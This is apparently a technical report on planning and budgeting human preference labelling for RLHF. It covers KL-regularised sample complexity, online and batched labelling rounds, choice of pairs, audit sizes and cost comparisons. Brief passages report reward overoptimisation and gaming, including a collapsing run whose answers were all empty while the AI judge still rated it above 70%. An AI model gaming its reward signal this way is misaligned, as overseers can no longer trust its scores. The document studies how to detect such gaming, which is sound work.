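This calculation isn't feasible for a real language model because it requires a known list of features and a separate design for every prompt, chosen from all possible answers. A lab could imitate it by instructing the model to write answers that vary in features the lab considers important, but this shortcut would miss any feature the lab hadn't thought of, and the proof doesn't cover it.

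### What KL regularisation changes

A fixed dataset looks less wasteful when the goal is only to do well on the KL-penalised objective. With good coverage, the number of labels needed grows only as 1/ε, where ε is now the shortfall in that objective. This is the same rate as in the bound from Wu and colleagues. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves that no method can improve on it in general.

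This rate is the same as the one for Kim and colleagues' fixed data, expressed in different units. The shortfall in the penalised objective equals β times the KL divergence from the target policy, and that divergence is at most the square of the distance between the weights. Dividing the distance by ten therefore divides the limit on the shortfall by 100, so 1/ε² in distance and 1/ε in shortfall describe the same growth. Interactive labelling can change whether the number of labels needed for precision is multiplied by the number needed for coverage or added to it.

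Zhao and colleagues achieve the sum with two stages. The lab first labels enough of the reference policy's answers to get every score roughly right. It trains an intermediate policy, labels that policy's answers and fits the final reward model to both batches. With η = 1/β, the stages need on the order of

η² · (coverage number) and η/ε

labels. Both carry a further factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Under a different measure of coverage, Zhao and colleagues could prove only a product, (coverage number) · η/ε. The table compares the two formulas, treating both coverage numbers as 1,000 and setting the shortfall at 0.01.

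| β | First stage | Second stage | Coverage added | Coverage multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 10 million | 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |

The advantage disappears at β = 0.01, the value Meta used for the smaller Llama 2 models. With such a weak penalty, a small error in a score changes the policy a lot, so the first stage has to be very accurate before the intermediate policy's answers are useful. These figures are upper bounds, so a real lab may need fewer labels, but they suggest that two rounds are enough only if the penalty is fairly strong.

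Other results don't need the coverage assumption. They bound regret, the total shortfall of all the policies the lab uses while it is learning. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T if the lab favours answers whose scores are uncertain. Earlier bounds grew with √T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten but log T by only 1.5.

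That proof uses numerical rewards. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives a similar bound for preference labels and for a family of penalties that includes KL. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) finds that regret can grow almost as slowly without deliberate exploration if the answers' features are diverse. A policy that gives varied answers may therefore explore well enough by sampling alone.

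### When the starting model never gives the good answer

With every method here, a good answer, or something like it, has to appear in the data before the model can learn to prefer it. Kim and colleagues cite two proofs that in the worst case any learner, interactive or not, needs roughly as many samples as the coverage number, which can grow exponentially as β falls. Interactive labelling reduces the number of samples needed for precision once a good answer has been found, but it can't avoid the initial search.

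The reference policy gives the excellent autumn answer D once in every 10,000 answers. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the lab needs about 30,000 answers, or 15,000 labelled pairs costing $19,500. If the policy gave D once in a billion answers, the lab would need 1.5 billion pairs for the same chance. It would then do better to get good answers from experts or a stronger model and add them to the first batch.

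Between these extremes, the policy can reach a distant target through intermediate policies. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with rejection sampling, which imitates a target policy by drawing answers from another policy and keeping only some of them. In an example with β = 0.1, going directly to the target keeps about one answer in 22,000. Going in 11 steps keeps about 40% at each step, because each policy is close to the next. Their calculation uses a known reward rather than labels, but interactive labelling works in a similar way, since each policy produces the next one's answers often enough to compare them.

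Exploring in the wrong way can waste even a good starting model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes a case with three equally likely answers, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. VPO, an existing method, favours answers whose scores are uncertain relative to a baseline. If the first pair leaves out the best answer, both poor answers stay uncertain relative to that baseline. VPO then keeps sampling them and comparing them with each other, which does nothing to resolve the uncertainty.

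With rewards of up to 1 and β = 0.1, Li and Yan prove that this has at least a 16% chance of lasting about 11,000 rounds, with one label per round. Always comparing new answers with the reference policy's can also fail, because if the reference policy is poor, nearly every new answer wins and the labels don't show which new answer is best. Their method compares one answer from the previous policy with one from the current policy, and its regret has no exponential factor. They prove this for a small set of answers with no prompts.

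### Caution, exploration and the rounds still to come

A lab that already has labels must decide whether to trust them or explore. The right choice depends partly on how long the lab can use what it learns. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) studies this question in multi-armed bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The learner starts with old data on each option and has T picks left.

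A cautious, or pessimistic, learner picks the option with the highest lower confidence bound, while an exploring learner picks the one with the highest upper bound. In the earlier example with 200 comparisons, the cautious learner picks answer B and the exploring learner picks answer C, which has so few comparisons that it could win nearly always. If only one pick remains, trying C risks a loss and can't lead to any later gain.

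Suppose a new answer has a 10% chance of being as good as D, which would beat the standard answer in 88% of comparisons, and a 90% chance of beating it in only 50%. B beats it in 73%. Trying the new answer 50 times instead of using B loses an average of 9.6 wins. If the lab then keeps the new answer only if it proved better, it gains an average of 0.015 wins per later pick. Exploration therefore makes up for the lost wins only if the lab has at least 690 picks left, including the 50 trials.

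Sentenac and colleagues prove the general pattern. The cautious learner has better guarantees when few picks remain and the old data is concentrated on some of the options, while the exploring learner has better guarantees when the remaining picks far outnumber the old data. If the old data covers all options equally, the exploring learner does at least as well as the cautious one however many picks remain.

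Their algorithm uses an exploration budget to switch between the two. It sets a safe level of reward slightly below what the cautious choice guarantees. Each cautious pick adds a small credit to the budget, and the algorithm explores only if its total reward would stay above the safe level even on pessimistic estimates. Future cautious picks count towards the credit, so a learner with a long horizon can explore early. If the horizon is unknown, the algorithm starts by assuming a horizon of two picks and doubles it each time those picks run out. Its guarantees are close to those of the better learner at any horizon, though the size of the credit determines whether it favours caution or exploration.

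A language model has far more possible answers than a bandit has options. Every trial in a bandit is also a decision with real consequences, whereas a lab can have people label an unusual answer without showing it to users. The lab pays for the label, but no user gets a worse answer. Exploration therefore has less of a downside for a lab than the bandit results imply, as long as the lab trains the model at least once more before release. Labels bought early can improve every later round, which is a reason to use some of them on answers the current policy rarely gives. In the last round before release, there is no later batch in which to follow up a promising answer, so the lab should use those labels mainly on the answers its users are about to receive.

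## Running labelling rounds: batch size, delay and choice of pairs

Theory supports collecting labels in rounds on the current model's answers, but it gives no usable figure for the size of a round. The strongest experimental evidence comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which used fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional training on 200,000. At $1.30 a label, this saves about $234,000. But the procedure updates the model after every 64 labels, far more often than vendors deliver them, so a lab has to decide how much of the saving to give up for a workable schedule.

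### Four procedures and one simulated labeller

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on demonstrations but not on preferences. The 200,000 training prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other topics. The team replaced human labellers with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers, turned the difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula and drew the choice using that probability, so it sometimes picked the lower-scoring answer.

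Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

- Offline: the lab collects every label on the starting model's answers, fits a reward model and then trains the policy.
- Periodic: after every 400 batches of 64, or 25,600 labels, the lab trains a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
- Online: the lab adjusts the existing reward model and policy after every batch of 64.
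- Information-directed: the lab works as in the online procedure, but also picks the pairs whose labels should be most informative.

In the online procedure, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt and the labeller compares two picked at random. The 64 choices update the reward model. The policy then trains on the labelled pairs, on the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16, and on 64 further prompts without labels.

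When the team updated the policy directly from the labels, without a separate reward model, the results were somewhat better than with offline training but much worse than with the online procedure.

### Finding the informative pairs

If an ordinary reward model gives each of two answers a 50% chance of winning, the answers may be equally good, or the model may need more training data to predict which is better. A label is useful mainly in the second case.

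To tell the two apart, the information-directed procedure adds 100 small networks to the reward model. One large shared network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of features, and each small network computes its own score from them. Each score is the sum of a fixed random part and a trainable part. Where there are labels, training makes the trainable parts compensate for the random ones, so the 100 scores end up close together. On unfamiliar answers, the random parts still have an effect, so the scores spread out. The small networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters, so this takes much less compute than an ensemble of complete reward models.

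Sixteen answers make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the procedure calculates the first answer's chance of winning under each of the 100 networks, then sends the labeller the pair for which these chances vary most. If half the networks predict a 90% chance and half predict 10%, the average is 50% and the variance is 0.16. The average is also 50% when all 100 networks predict 50%, but the variance is then zero.

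One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was negative or positive. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so choosing between them shows which answer the labeller prefers.

### The small term that prevents collapse

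Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, ε, to the signal that trains the policy. For each answer in a pair, the signal is

p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's estimate of that answer's chance of beating the other one. A positive signal makes the answer likelier and a negative one makes it rarer.

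Suppose B has a 70% chance of beating A. Without ε, the signals are +0.20 for B and −0.20 for A. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. The gap stays the same, but both signals rise by 0.05, which slightly favours the answers the policy wrote. Without ε, pushing A down can shift probability to answers that nobody has sampled or scored, which is a plausible cause of the collapse.

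The team also tried going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, but both gave a worse policy than the added term.

The procedure also has a KL penalty, but it measures distance from a moving average of recent policies instead of the original reference policy. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy moves without setting a fixed KL budget for the whole run. Frequent new labels are needed to correct the errors that a fixed budget would limit.

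### The measured gain and the projected one

The measured gain is more than tenfold at about 20,000 labels. Asghari and colleagues say that earlier work on choosing informative answers reported twofold to fivefold gains, on a much narrower range of prompts.

They also project that one million labels would match a billion offline labels, a thousandfold gain. This comes from fitting each procedure's win rate w after n labels with the curve

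w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

and extending it. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection stretches the offline curve 5,000-fold. It is also very sensitive to b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for the offline one. If it were only 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million labels would be about 70. No lab should plan a budget around the thousandfold figure.

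The tenfold gain is much better supported, but it comes from a single simulated labeller with fixed standards. The same simulator judged the final policies, so the test could not show whether they had learned to score well in ways that people would dislike. The paper also deliberately leaves out some of the detail needed to reproduce the results.

### What the saving is worth

If the tenfold gain held for every kind of label, its value would depend almost entirely on the price:

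| Source of labels | Price per label | Cost of 20,000 | Cost of 200,000 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | $0.0102 | $204 | $2,040 | $1,836 |
| Crowdworker | $1.30 | $26,000 | $260,000 | $234,000 |
| Lawyer, 15 minutes at $100 an hour | $25 | $500,000 | $5,000,000 | $4,500,000 |

The saving would barely pay for a day or two of an engineer's time if an AI judge does the labelling, but it could determine whether the project goes ahead if lawyers do it.

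Human labels also take time to collect. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels mean 313 updates. If each update waits a day for its labels, the run takes more than ten months. If a vendor could deliver 200,000 offline labels in six weeks, the online run would finish 271 days later. The $234,000 saving would make up for the delay only if each day cost the lab less than about $860.

Labelling is quick, so a lab could keep a team on call instead. Suppose 16 people each label four pairs per batch at five minutes a pair, then wait ten minutes while the lab updates the model and samples new answers. Each cycle takes half an hour, so 313 cycles take about 157 hours, or four working weeks. Paying people while they wait raises the price from $1.30 to $1.95 a label and the total to $39,000. That would still save $221,000. But every label affects the model within minutes, before anyone can check its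 quality, and a new team's early batches are often the worst.

### Larger and fewer rounds

The periodic procedure suits a vendor's weekly deliveries much better. Each period of 25,600 labels costs $33,280, and eight deliveries would cover all 200,000 prompts. Asghari and colleagues found that it improved on offline training less than the online procedures did, and they note that the improvement grows as the period gets shorter. A lab that buys only 20,000 labels gets no benefit from periods this long, because it never has enough labels for the first update.

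Such a lab needs shorter periods. The table shows some ways to divide 20,000 labels, assuming that each round costs $500 in staff time to send out, check and load.

| Labels per round | Rounds | Duration at one day per round | Duration at one week per round | Labels and staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 313 | 10 months | 6 years | $182,500 |
| 500 | 40 | 40 days | 9 months | $46,000 |
| 2,500 | 8 | 8 days | 8 weeks | $30,000 |
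| 5,000 | 4 | 4 days | 4 weeks | $28,000 |

The experiment tested no batch sizes between 64 and 25,600 labels per update, so we don't know how much efficiency rounds of 2,500 or 5,000 would lose. Even if rounds of 5,000 needed twice as many labels in total, the lab would pay $56,000 and finish in eight weeks, still spending over $200,000 less than it would on offline labels.

Other experiments suggest that a few rounds bring much of the benefit. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran three rounds of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model as the labeller. On general prompts, the win rate was 78.1% after the first round, 87.1% after the second and 91.2% after the third. Each round also added labels, so the rise is not due to the number of rounds alone. In the four-round simulation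 by Wolf and colleagues, gains levelled off after about three rounds.

When Xu and colleagues sent doubtful AI labels to people, spreading the human labels over several rounds beat collecting them all at once by up to 4.2%, but even smaller batches had no clear benefit. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) found in *Reviving The Classics* that small batches helped their own methods for choosing pairs, but they found no clear trend for other methods. Small batches should matter more when the lab selects the pairs, because a lab using an old reward model may choose many pairs that answer the same question before it gets the first label back.

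The first round should still be larger than the rest if the starting model rarely gives good answers.

### How old the answers can be

A lab can also shorten the schedule by keeping several batches with labellers at once. If labels take a day to come back and labellers always have ten batches, 313 updates take about a month, but every label is then for answers from a policy ten updates old.

Early evidence that the timing of answers matters comes from Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They compared online and offline training of 770-million-parameter policies on four public datasets, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true standard. Offline training used the stored pairs directly. Online training used new answers from the current policy, judged by a smaller preference model fitted to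 the same pairs. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

Neither side received new labels from the true standard, so the gap measures the benefit of training on current answers. Fresh labels would add to that benefit. The smaller preference model also became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the stored pairs, and fresh labels correct this error.

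Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online result, but training on the same pairs in random order lost most of the advantage on three of the four datasets. Light shuffling did no harm, so answers can be slightly out of date without hurting training. The team also trained the starting model offline on pairs written by the final online policies, but it improved only slightly.

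More recent studies of delay use automatically checked rewards, mostly for mathematics. One of them, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), reports that a larger lag between the policy that writes the answers and the one in training slows early progress. It separates lag that builds up while the model is writing from lag that builds up while finished answers wait. With human labels, almost all of the lag would come from waiting. A lab could therefore have few batches out for labelling at the start, when the policy changes fastest, and more later.

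The training algorithm affects how much delay a lab can accept. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the paper's method scored between 46.3% and 46.6% whether it collected new answers every 8 updates or every 128. At 128 updates, a model trained with the common method GRPO scored 39.0%, or 40.7% with a standard correction for old answers.

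A reward model's scores, unlike a program's verdicts, become less reliable as the policy changes, so human labelling may tolerate less delay than these results suggest. But late labels do less damage in a design like Google DeepMind's, where only the reward model depends on them and the policy trains mostly on its own current answers, whereas with DPO the policy itself trains on the old pairs.

### Which pairs to label

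Shen and colleagues start from a classical measure of how much a set of labels reveals about a reward model's weights:

information = Σ p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

Here Δφ lists the differences between two answers' features, and p is the predicted chance that the first answer wins. A pair is informative if the answers differ in many ways and the winner is hard to predict. The formula gives a matrix for each batch, and the lab picks the batch whose matrix has the largest determinant. With two unrelated features and evenly matched answers, the determinant is proportional to the number of labels on one feature times the number on the other. Ten labels on a single feature score 0, a split of nine and one scores 9, and an even split scores 25. The rule therefore spreads labels over everything the reward model needs to learn.

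In tests on two datasets with models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, rules of this kind gave the best and most consistent reward models among eight options. Comparing answers to different prompts made labelling more efficient still, although people may find these comparisons harder.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion for DPO in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected candidate answers from 30 open models and had a language model judge one pair per prompt. They used the labels both to run DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model and to train a reward model. The table shows the improvement in points over the starting model.

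| Rule for choosing the pair | DPO, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The team treats differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random for DPO and about the same for the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large expected gap was far better for DPO, mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. With these pairs, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better DPO results than 60,000 random ones. At human prices, buying 10,000 labels instead of 60,000 would save $65,000, minus the compute cost of sampling answers from many models.

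The results conflict less than they seem to, because DPO and reward models use labels differently. DPO trains the policy directly on each labelled pair, so a pair of nearly equal answers pushes the policy in an almost random direction. A reward model can learn from such pairs because it combines many of them before it influences the policy. The Google DeepMind procedure benefits from both uncertain pairs and pairs with a large gap. It buys labels on the most uncertain pairs, then trains the policy on the answers with the highest and lowest scores. A lab that uses DPO should choose pairs with a large gap in quality, while a lab with a separate reward model has more reason to choose uncertain pairs.

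### When random choice is good enough

Choosing which pairs to label does not always help. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested this in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and AI judges as labellers. Their method first picks the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit scores. The table gives harmlessness win rates against the starting model, averaged over three runs.

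| Judge | Policy | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |

Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's answers are informative enough for a random pair to work well. The candidates also all came from a single policy, so they probably differed less than answers from 30 models. The method also chose pairs that the policy could already rank confidently, unlike the 100-network rule, which selects for disagreement. The study tested only this method, so it is weak evidence against the others.

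Selecting pairs took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 seconds for choosing them at random. This is a serious delay when an AI judge answers immediately, but it hardly matters when people take a day to answer.

Selecting pairs did help in runs that were prone to collapse. With a safety-focused reward model as the judge, training on random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's average accuracy on general tests by 9.6 points, with large differences between runs, while training on selected pairs left it unchanged. In one collapsing Gemma run, all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500, yet the judge's win rate was above 70%. In every round, a lab should read some answers and run a few general tests as well as checking the win rate.

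Noisy labels also reduce the benefit of selecting pairs carefully. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that selection methods will perform about equally when labels are very noisy, and human labels with 63% agreement may be that noisy. It also found that the best pairs depend on the model being trained, since two models gave markedly different results on the same selected datasets. Labels on pairs chosen for the current model may therefore be less useful to the lab's next model than labels on random pairs.

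A lab can train the policy to write more informative answers instead of choosing among finished ones. Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for answers unlike those already compared. After three rounds, the win rate with the bonus was 92.8% on general prompts, against 91.2% for plain DPO, and 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2, against 36.1%. The bonus needs tuning, because doubling it lowered the win rate on general prompts to 89.6%, below plain DPO.

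They also tested which policies should generate the two answers. The win rate was 92.5% when both came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous policy and the other from the original model. The average reward was also clearly lower in the second case. Li and Yan recommend, on theoretical grounds, pairing an answer from the previous policy with one from the current policy, but this experiment did not test that.

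There is less evidence on which prompts to label. Asghari and colleagues used each prompt once, in random order, and left the choice of prompts to future work. Until someone tests a better rule, a sensible default is to label a random sample of recent user prompts once each. The lab can skip pairs whose two answers mean the same thing, which gives some of the benefit of choosing pairs without needing 100 extra networks.

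### What to do while labels are out

While a lab waits for new labels, it can keep training the policy against the current reward model on unlabelled prompts. But this risks overoptimisation and moves the policy's answers away from those that people are judging. A safer option is to train a copy within a tight KL limit and return to the saved policy if the new labels show that the copy is worse.

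The lab can also use the reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues to refit the reward model to the labels it already has. In single runs on summarisation, the win rate rose from 68.6% with two stages to 74.4% with four, and a fifth stage added only 0.5 points.

Refitting the reward model every 100,000 training samples worked much better than refitting it every 10,000. PPO trains a second network to predict rewards, and that network's predictions were poor for about the first 20,000 samples after each change of reward model. The Google DeepMind update has no such network, which may be one reason it can change the reward model after every 64 labels.

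The wait for human labels is also a good time to test an AI judge on the same batch, which costs about $51 for 5,000 pairs. Comparing the judge's labels with the human ones then shows which kinds of prompts still need people in the next round and which the judge can label without delay.

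## Drawing up the budget and deciding when to buy more

A lab can spend less than $2,000 on labels to find out whether it needs a contract that costs hundreds of thousands. The procedure below starts with the cheapest steps because their results may make the contract unnecessary.

1. Price the options. The lab asks vendors early for quotes and delivery dates, and works out the price per usable label. Prices vary widely: Liu and colleagues put their own cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, although some of their annotators were authors who worked unpaid.
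2. Test the old data. People label 400 pairs of the current model's answers ($520), and the lab checks how well a reward model trained on the old labels predicts their choices. A large dataset still needs this test. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial dataset, performance hardly improved.
3. Set the KL budget from the number of labels. The lab finds a good K at one dataset size and raises it by at most log(M₂/M₁) when the number of labels grows from M₁ to M₂. Comparing two settings of K takes 385 human judgements ($501).
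4. Try AI feedback. About 40,000 AI labels cost $408, and in the tests by Banerjee and colleagues most of the gains came within a few hundred dollars.
5. Audit the result with people. Another 385 judgements ($501) show whether the new policy beats the current one.
6. Buy fresh labels where the audit shows a gap, retrain, and audit again.

Steps 2 to 5 cost $1,930, plus staff time. A lab that stops after step 5 because the policy is good enough does not have to pay for the contract.

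### How large an audit has to be

In an audit, people compare the current policy's answers with those of a fixed baseline, such as the starting model, on a random sample of prompts. Suppose people prefer the policy's answer in a share w of all comparisons. To estimate w to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the lab needs

n = 1.96² · w(1 − w) / e²

judgements. This number is largest when w is 50%, where it comes to 0.96/e².

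| Margin of error | Judgements | Cost at $1.30 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | $126 | $2,425 |
| 5 points | 385 | $501 | $9,625 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | $3,121 | $60,025 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | $12,485 | $240,100 |

If the policy wins 53% of 385 comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from 48% to 58%, so it may be worse than the baseline. With 2,401 comparisons, the range is 51% to 55%. The smaller audit, run after each round, will catch a serious failure, and the larger one is worth paying for before a release or a big purchase of labels.

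To test whether a new policy beats the previous one, the lab should compare the two directly. If it instead compares each with the starting model in a separate audit of 385 judgements, the margin of error on the difference between the two win rates is seven points. The lab should also use as many prompts as possible. Five people judging answers to each of 77 prompts produce 385 judgements but cover only 77 prompts.

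A good overall win rate can hide a weakness on one kind of prompt. If specialist questions make up 20% of prompts, a random audit of 400 contains about 80 of them, and the win rate on those is uncertain by 11 points. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having an AI judge rate every answer and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the types of answer where the judge is worse at predicting people's ratings.

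Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 15% of everyday questions and 40% of specialist ones. The best division of 400 human ratings is then 284 everyday and 116 specialist. The lab has to weight the two groups by their real shares when calculating the overall win rate. This division improves the precision of the overall figure only as much as 20 extra ratings would, but it cuts the margin of error for specialist questions from 11 points to 9.

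*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises labs that combine people with an AI judge in an audit to estimate beforehand whether the judge will save enough human labels to be worth using. Labs should adjust the judge's instructions on separate data, because a judge tuned on the audit sample would look more accurate there than elsewhere. They should also collect at least 30 human labels for each condition. This is only the minimum for the statistical test, and 30 human labels alone would leave a margin of error of 18 points.

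Labs often look at audit results as they come in, which increases the risk of a false alarm. If a lab tests a growing sample five times at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% instead of 5%. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that stays valid however often the lab looks. In the paper's tests, humans labeled 5%, 10% or 15% of items (about 500, 1,000 or 1,500).

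The method remained valid in one test where the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.82 and in another where all the judges failed together on about 8% of items. Poor judges make the audit less efficient but don't bias it, because the correction relies on people labeling a random sample of items.

### Signals for buying fresh labels

The clearest reason to buy more labels is that the reward model's score keeps rising while the human win rate stays flat. To compare the two, the lab can turn the scores into a predicted win rate by averaging σ(policy's score − baseline's score) over the audited prompts. Suppose the predicted win rate rises from 58% to 66% to 73% over three checkpoints, while the human win rate is 57%, 59% and 58%, each from 385 judgements. The final gap is 15 points, three times the margin of error, so the reward model is overrating the current answers. The comparison is fair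 if the auditors are as reliable as the original labellers, because the reward model has learned to predict those labellers' choices, including their mistakes.

Falling agreement between people and the AI judge on current outputs is another reason to buy new labels, but agreement can also fall for a harmless reason, which is that answers become harder to tell apart as the policy improves. Meta collected preference data for *Llama 2* in 14 weekly batches, and over that time raters called far more pairs nearly equal and expressed fewer strong preferences. To rule this out before buying, the lab should have two people judge each pair and track how often they agree with each other. This costs $1,001 for 385 pairs.

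| What the audit shows | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score rises, human win rate stays flat | Overoptimisation | Buy labels on current answers |
| Judge agrees less with people, people still agree with each other | The judge fails on the new answers | Buy human labels for the affected prompts |
| Judge agrees less with people, people also agree less with each other | The answers are close in quality, or raters cannot judge them | Test the raters before buying |

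The lab can test its raters by adding 50 pairs in which an expert has planted an error in one answer. If raters reject 45 of the 50 faulty answers, they can judge the task, and low agreement on other pairs probably means that the answers are about equally good. Extra labels on those other pairs will bring little improvement. If raters reject only about half of the faulty answers, they are guessing, and the lab needs better raters or a tighter KL budget.

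### Signals for tightening the KL budget

Sometimes the audit shows a gap but new labels can't arrive in time. If the release is in ten days and the vendor needs three weeks, the lab can lower K by returning to an earlier checkpoint. Auditing five checkpoints, with 385 judgements each, costs about $2,500. The winner's score will be too high, however. If all five are equally good, chance alone will make the top scorer look about three points better than it is.

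The remedy is to audit the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts. Asghari and colleagues did this with their simulated labeller. In the offline procedure, they saved the policy after every 160 updates, picked the version with the highest win rate on 1,000 test prompts, and did the final evaluation on another 1,000.

A lab should also tighten K when raters can't judge the task. Raters who can't follow a proof may consistently choose the more confident answer, and the reward model will then learn to favour confidence however many labels the lab buys. Asghari and colleagues suggest using AI to help raters, for example by asking them to check a model's explanation of why one answer is better. They haven't tested this, so a lab should first try it on pairs of answers with planted errors.

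### A $500,000 contract under three plans

Suppose a lab has $500,000 and six weeks, the size of the contract that the lecture accompanying Lambert's RLHF Book calls typical. It is considering three plans:

- One batch: people label the starting model's answers for six weeks, then the lab trains the policy.
- Three rounds: the lab retrains after each third of the labels. Each time, it fits the reward model to all the labels so far and restarts the policy from the reference model.
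- AI labels: an AI judge supplies all the training labels, and people audit the result.

The comparison below is an illustration, not a forecast. It uses the formula for the largest gain that M labels can support, σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), and these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Staff time | $40,000 |
| Audits | $10,000, enough for three of about 2,400 judgements |
| Money left for human labels | $450,000, or $75,000 a week |
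| Price per human label | $1.30 |
| Labels discarded | 20% |
| Agreement between raters | 63%, so each label counts as 0.26 of a perfect one |
| How widely labels generalise (p) | 0.01 |
| Value of a label on a retrained policy's answers | Twice that of a label on the starting model's |
| Pause for retraining between rounds | Half a week, with no labelling |
| AI labels | 100,000 at 1.02 cents |
| Correlation between the judge's preferences and people's | 0.9 |

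With one batch, the lab buys 346,000 labels and keeps 277,000, which count as 72,000 perfect ones. The formula gives a gain of 3.81σ.

With three rounds, the two pauses leave five weeks for labelling. The lab buys 288,000 labels and keeps 231,000, which count as 60,000 perfect labels before adjusting for freshness. A third of these are for the starting model's answers and count once, while the other two-thirds are fresher and count double. This raises the total to 100,000 and gives a gain of 3.90σ.

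The AI judge decides each label by a majority of 32 votes, so the calculation assumes its labels match its preferences exactly. With 100,000 labels, the policy could gain 3.90σ by the judge's standards. If the judge's preferences combine true quality with unrelated factors, true quality would rise by only 0.9 times as much, or 3.51σ. The calculation includes no freshness bonus for AI labels, because Banerjee and colleagues found that extra synthetic data soon stopped helping.

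| Plan | Gain | Cost | Ready after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 3.81σ | $500,000 | 6.5 weeks |
| Three rounds | 3.90σ | $425,000 | 6.5 weeks |
| AI labels with a human audit | 3.51σ | $51,000 | 1.5 weeks |

Three rounds of labelling give the best policy. If the spread of quality stays the same, that policy would win about 61% of comparisons with the policy from AI labels, but only 52% with the policy from a single batch. An audit of 2,400 judgements could barely detect the difference between three rounds and one batch. The case for three rounds over one batch therefore depends partly on the $75,000 saved and on the chance to find a serious problem after two weeks instead of six.

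The lab would pay $374,000 more for three rounds of human labels than for AI labels, or about $96,000 for each extra 0.1σ. The AI-label plan finishes while the vendor is still calibrating its raters, so the lab can run it first and then use the audit to decide how much of the remaining $449,000 to spend on human labels.

### Where the ranking changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the point at which one plan overtakes another.

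| Assumption (starting value) | AI labels beat one batch | AI labels beat three rounds | One batch beats three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per label ($1.30) | Above $4.00 | Above $5.50 | Never |
| Rater agreement (63%) | Below 54% | Below 53% | Never |
| Each pause for retraining (0.5 weeks) | No effect | Above 2.4 weeks | Above 1.2 weeks |
| Time for labelling and pauses (6 weeks) | Below 2.0 weeks | Below 2.2 weeks | Below 2.5 weeks |

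Many labs will face prices high enough to change the ranking. At $25 a label, three rounds would gain only 3.05σ, far less than AI labels. But labs pay that much for specialist judgements, which an AI judge is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the specialists agree with each other 80% of the time, and the judge's correlation with people's preferences is 0.8 instead of 0.9. Three rounds then lead again, 3.31σ to 3.12σ. A high price alone is therefore not a good reason to replace experts with AI.

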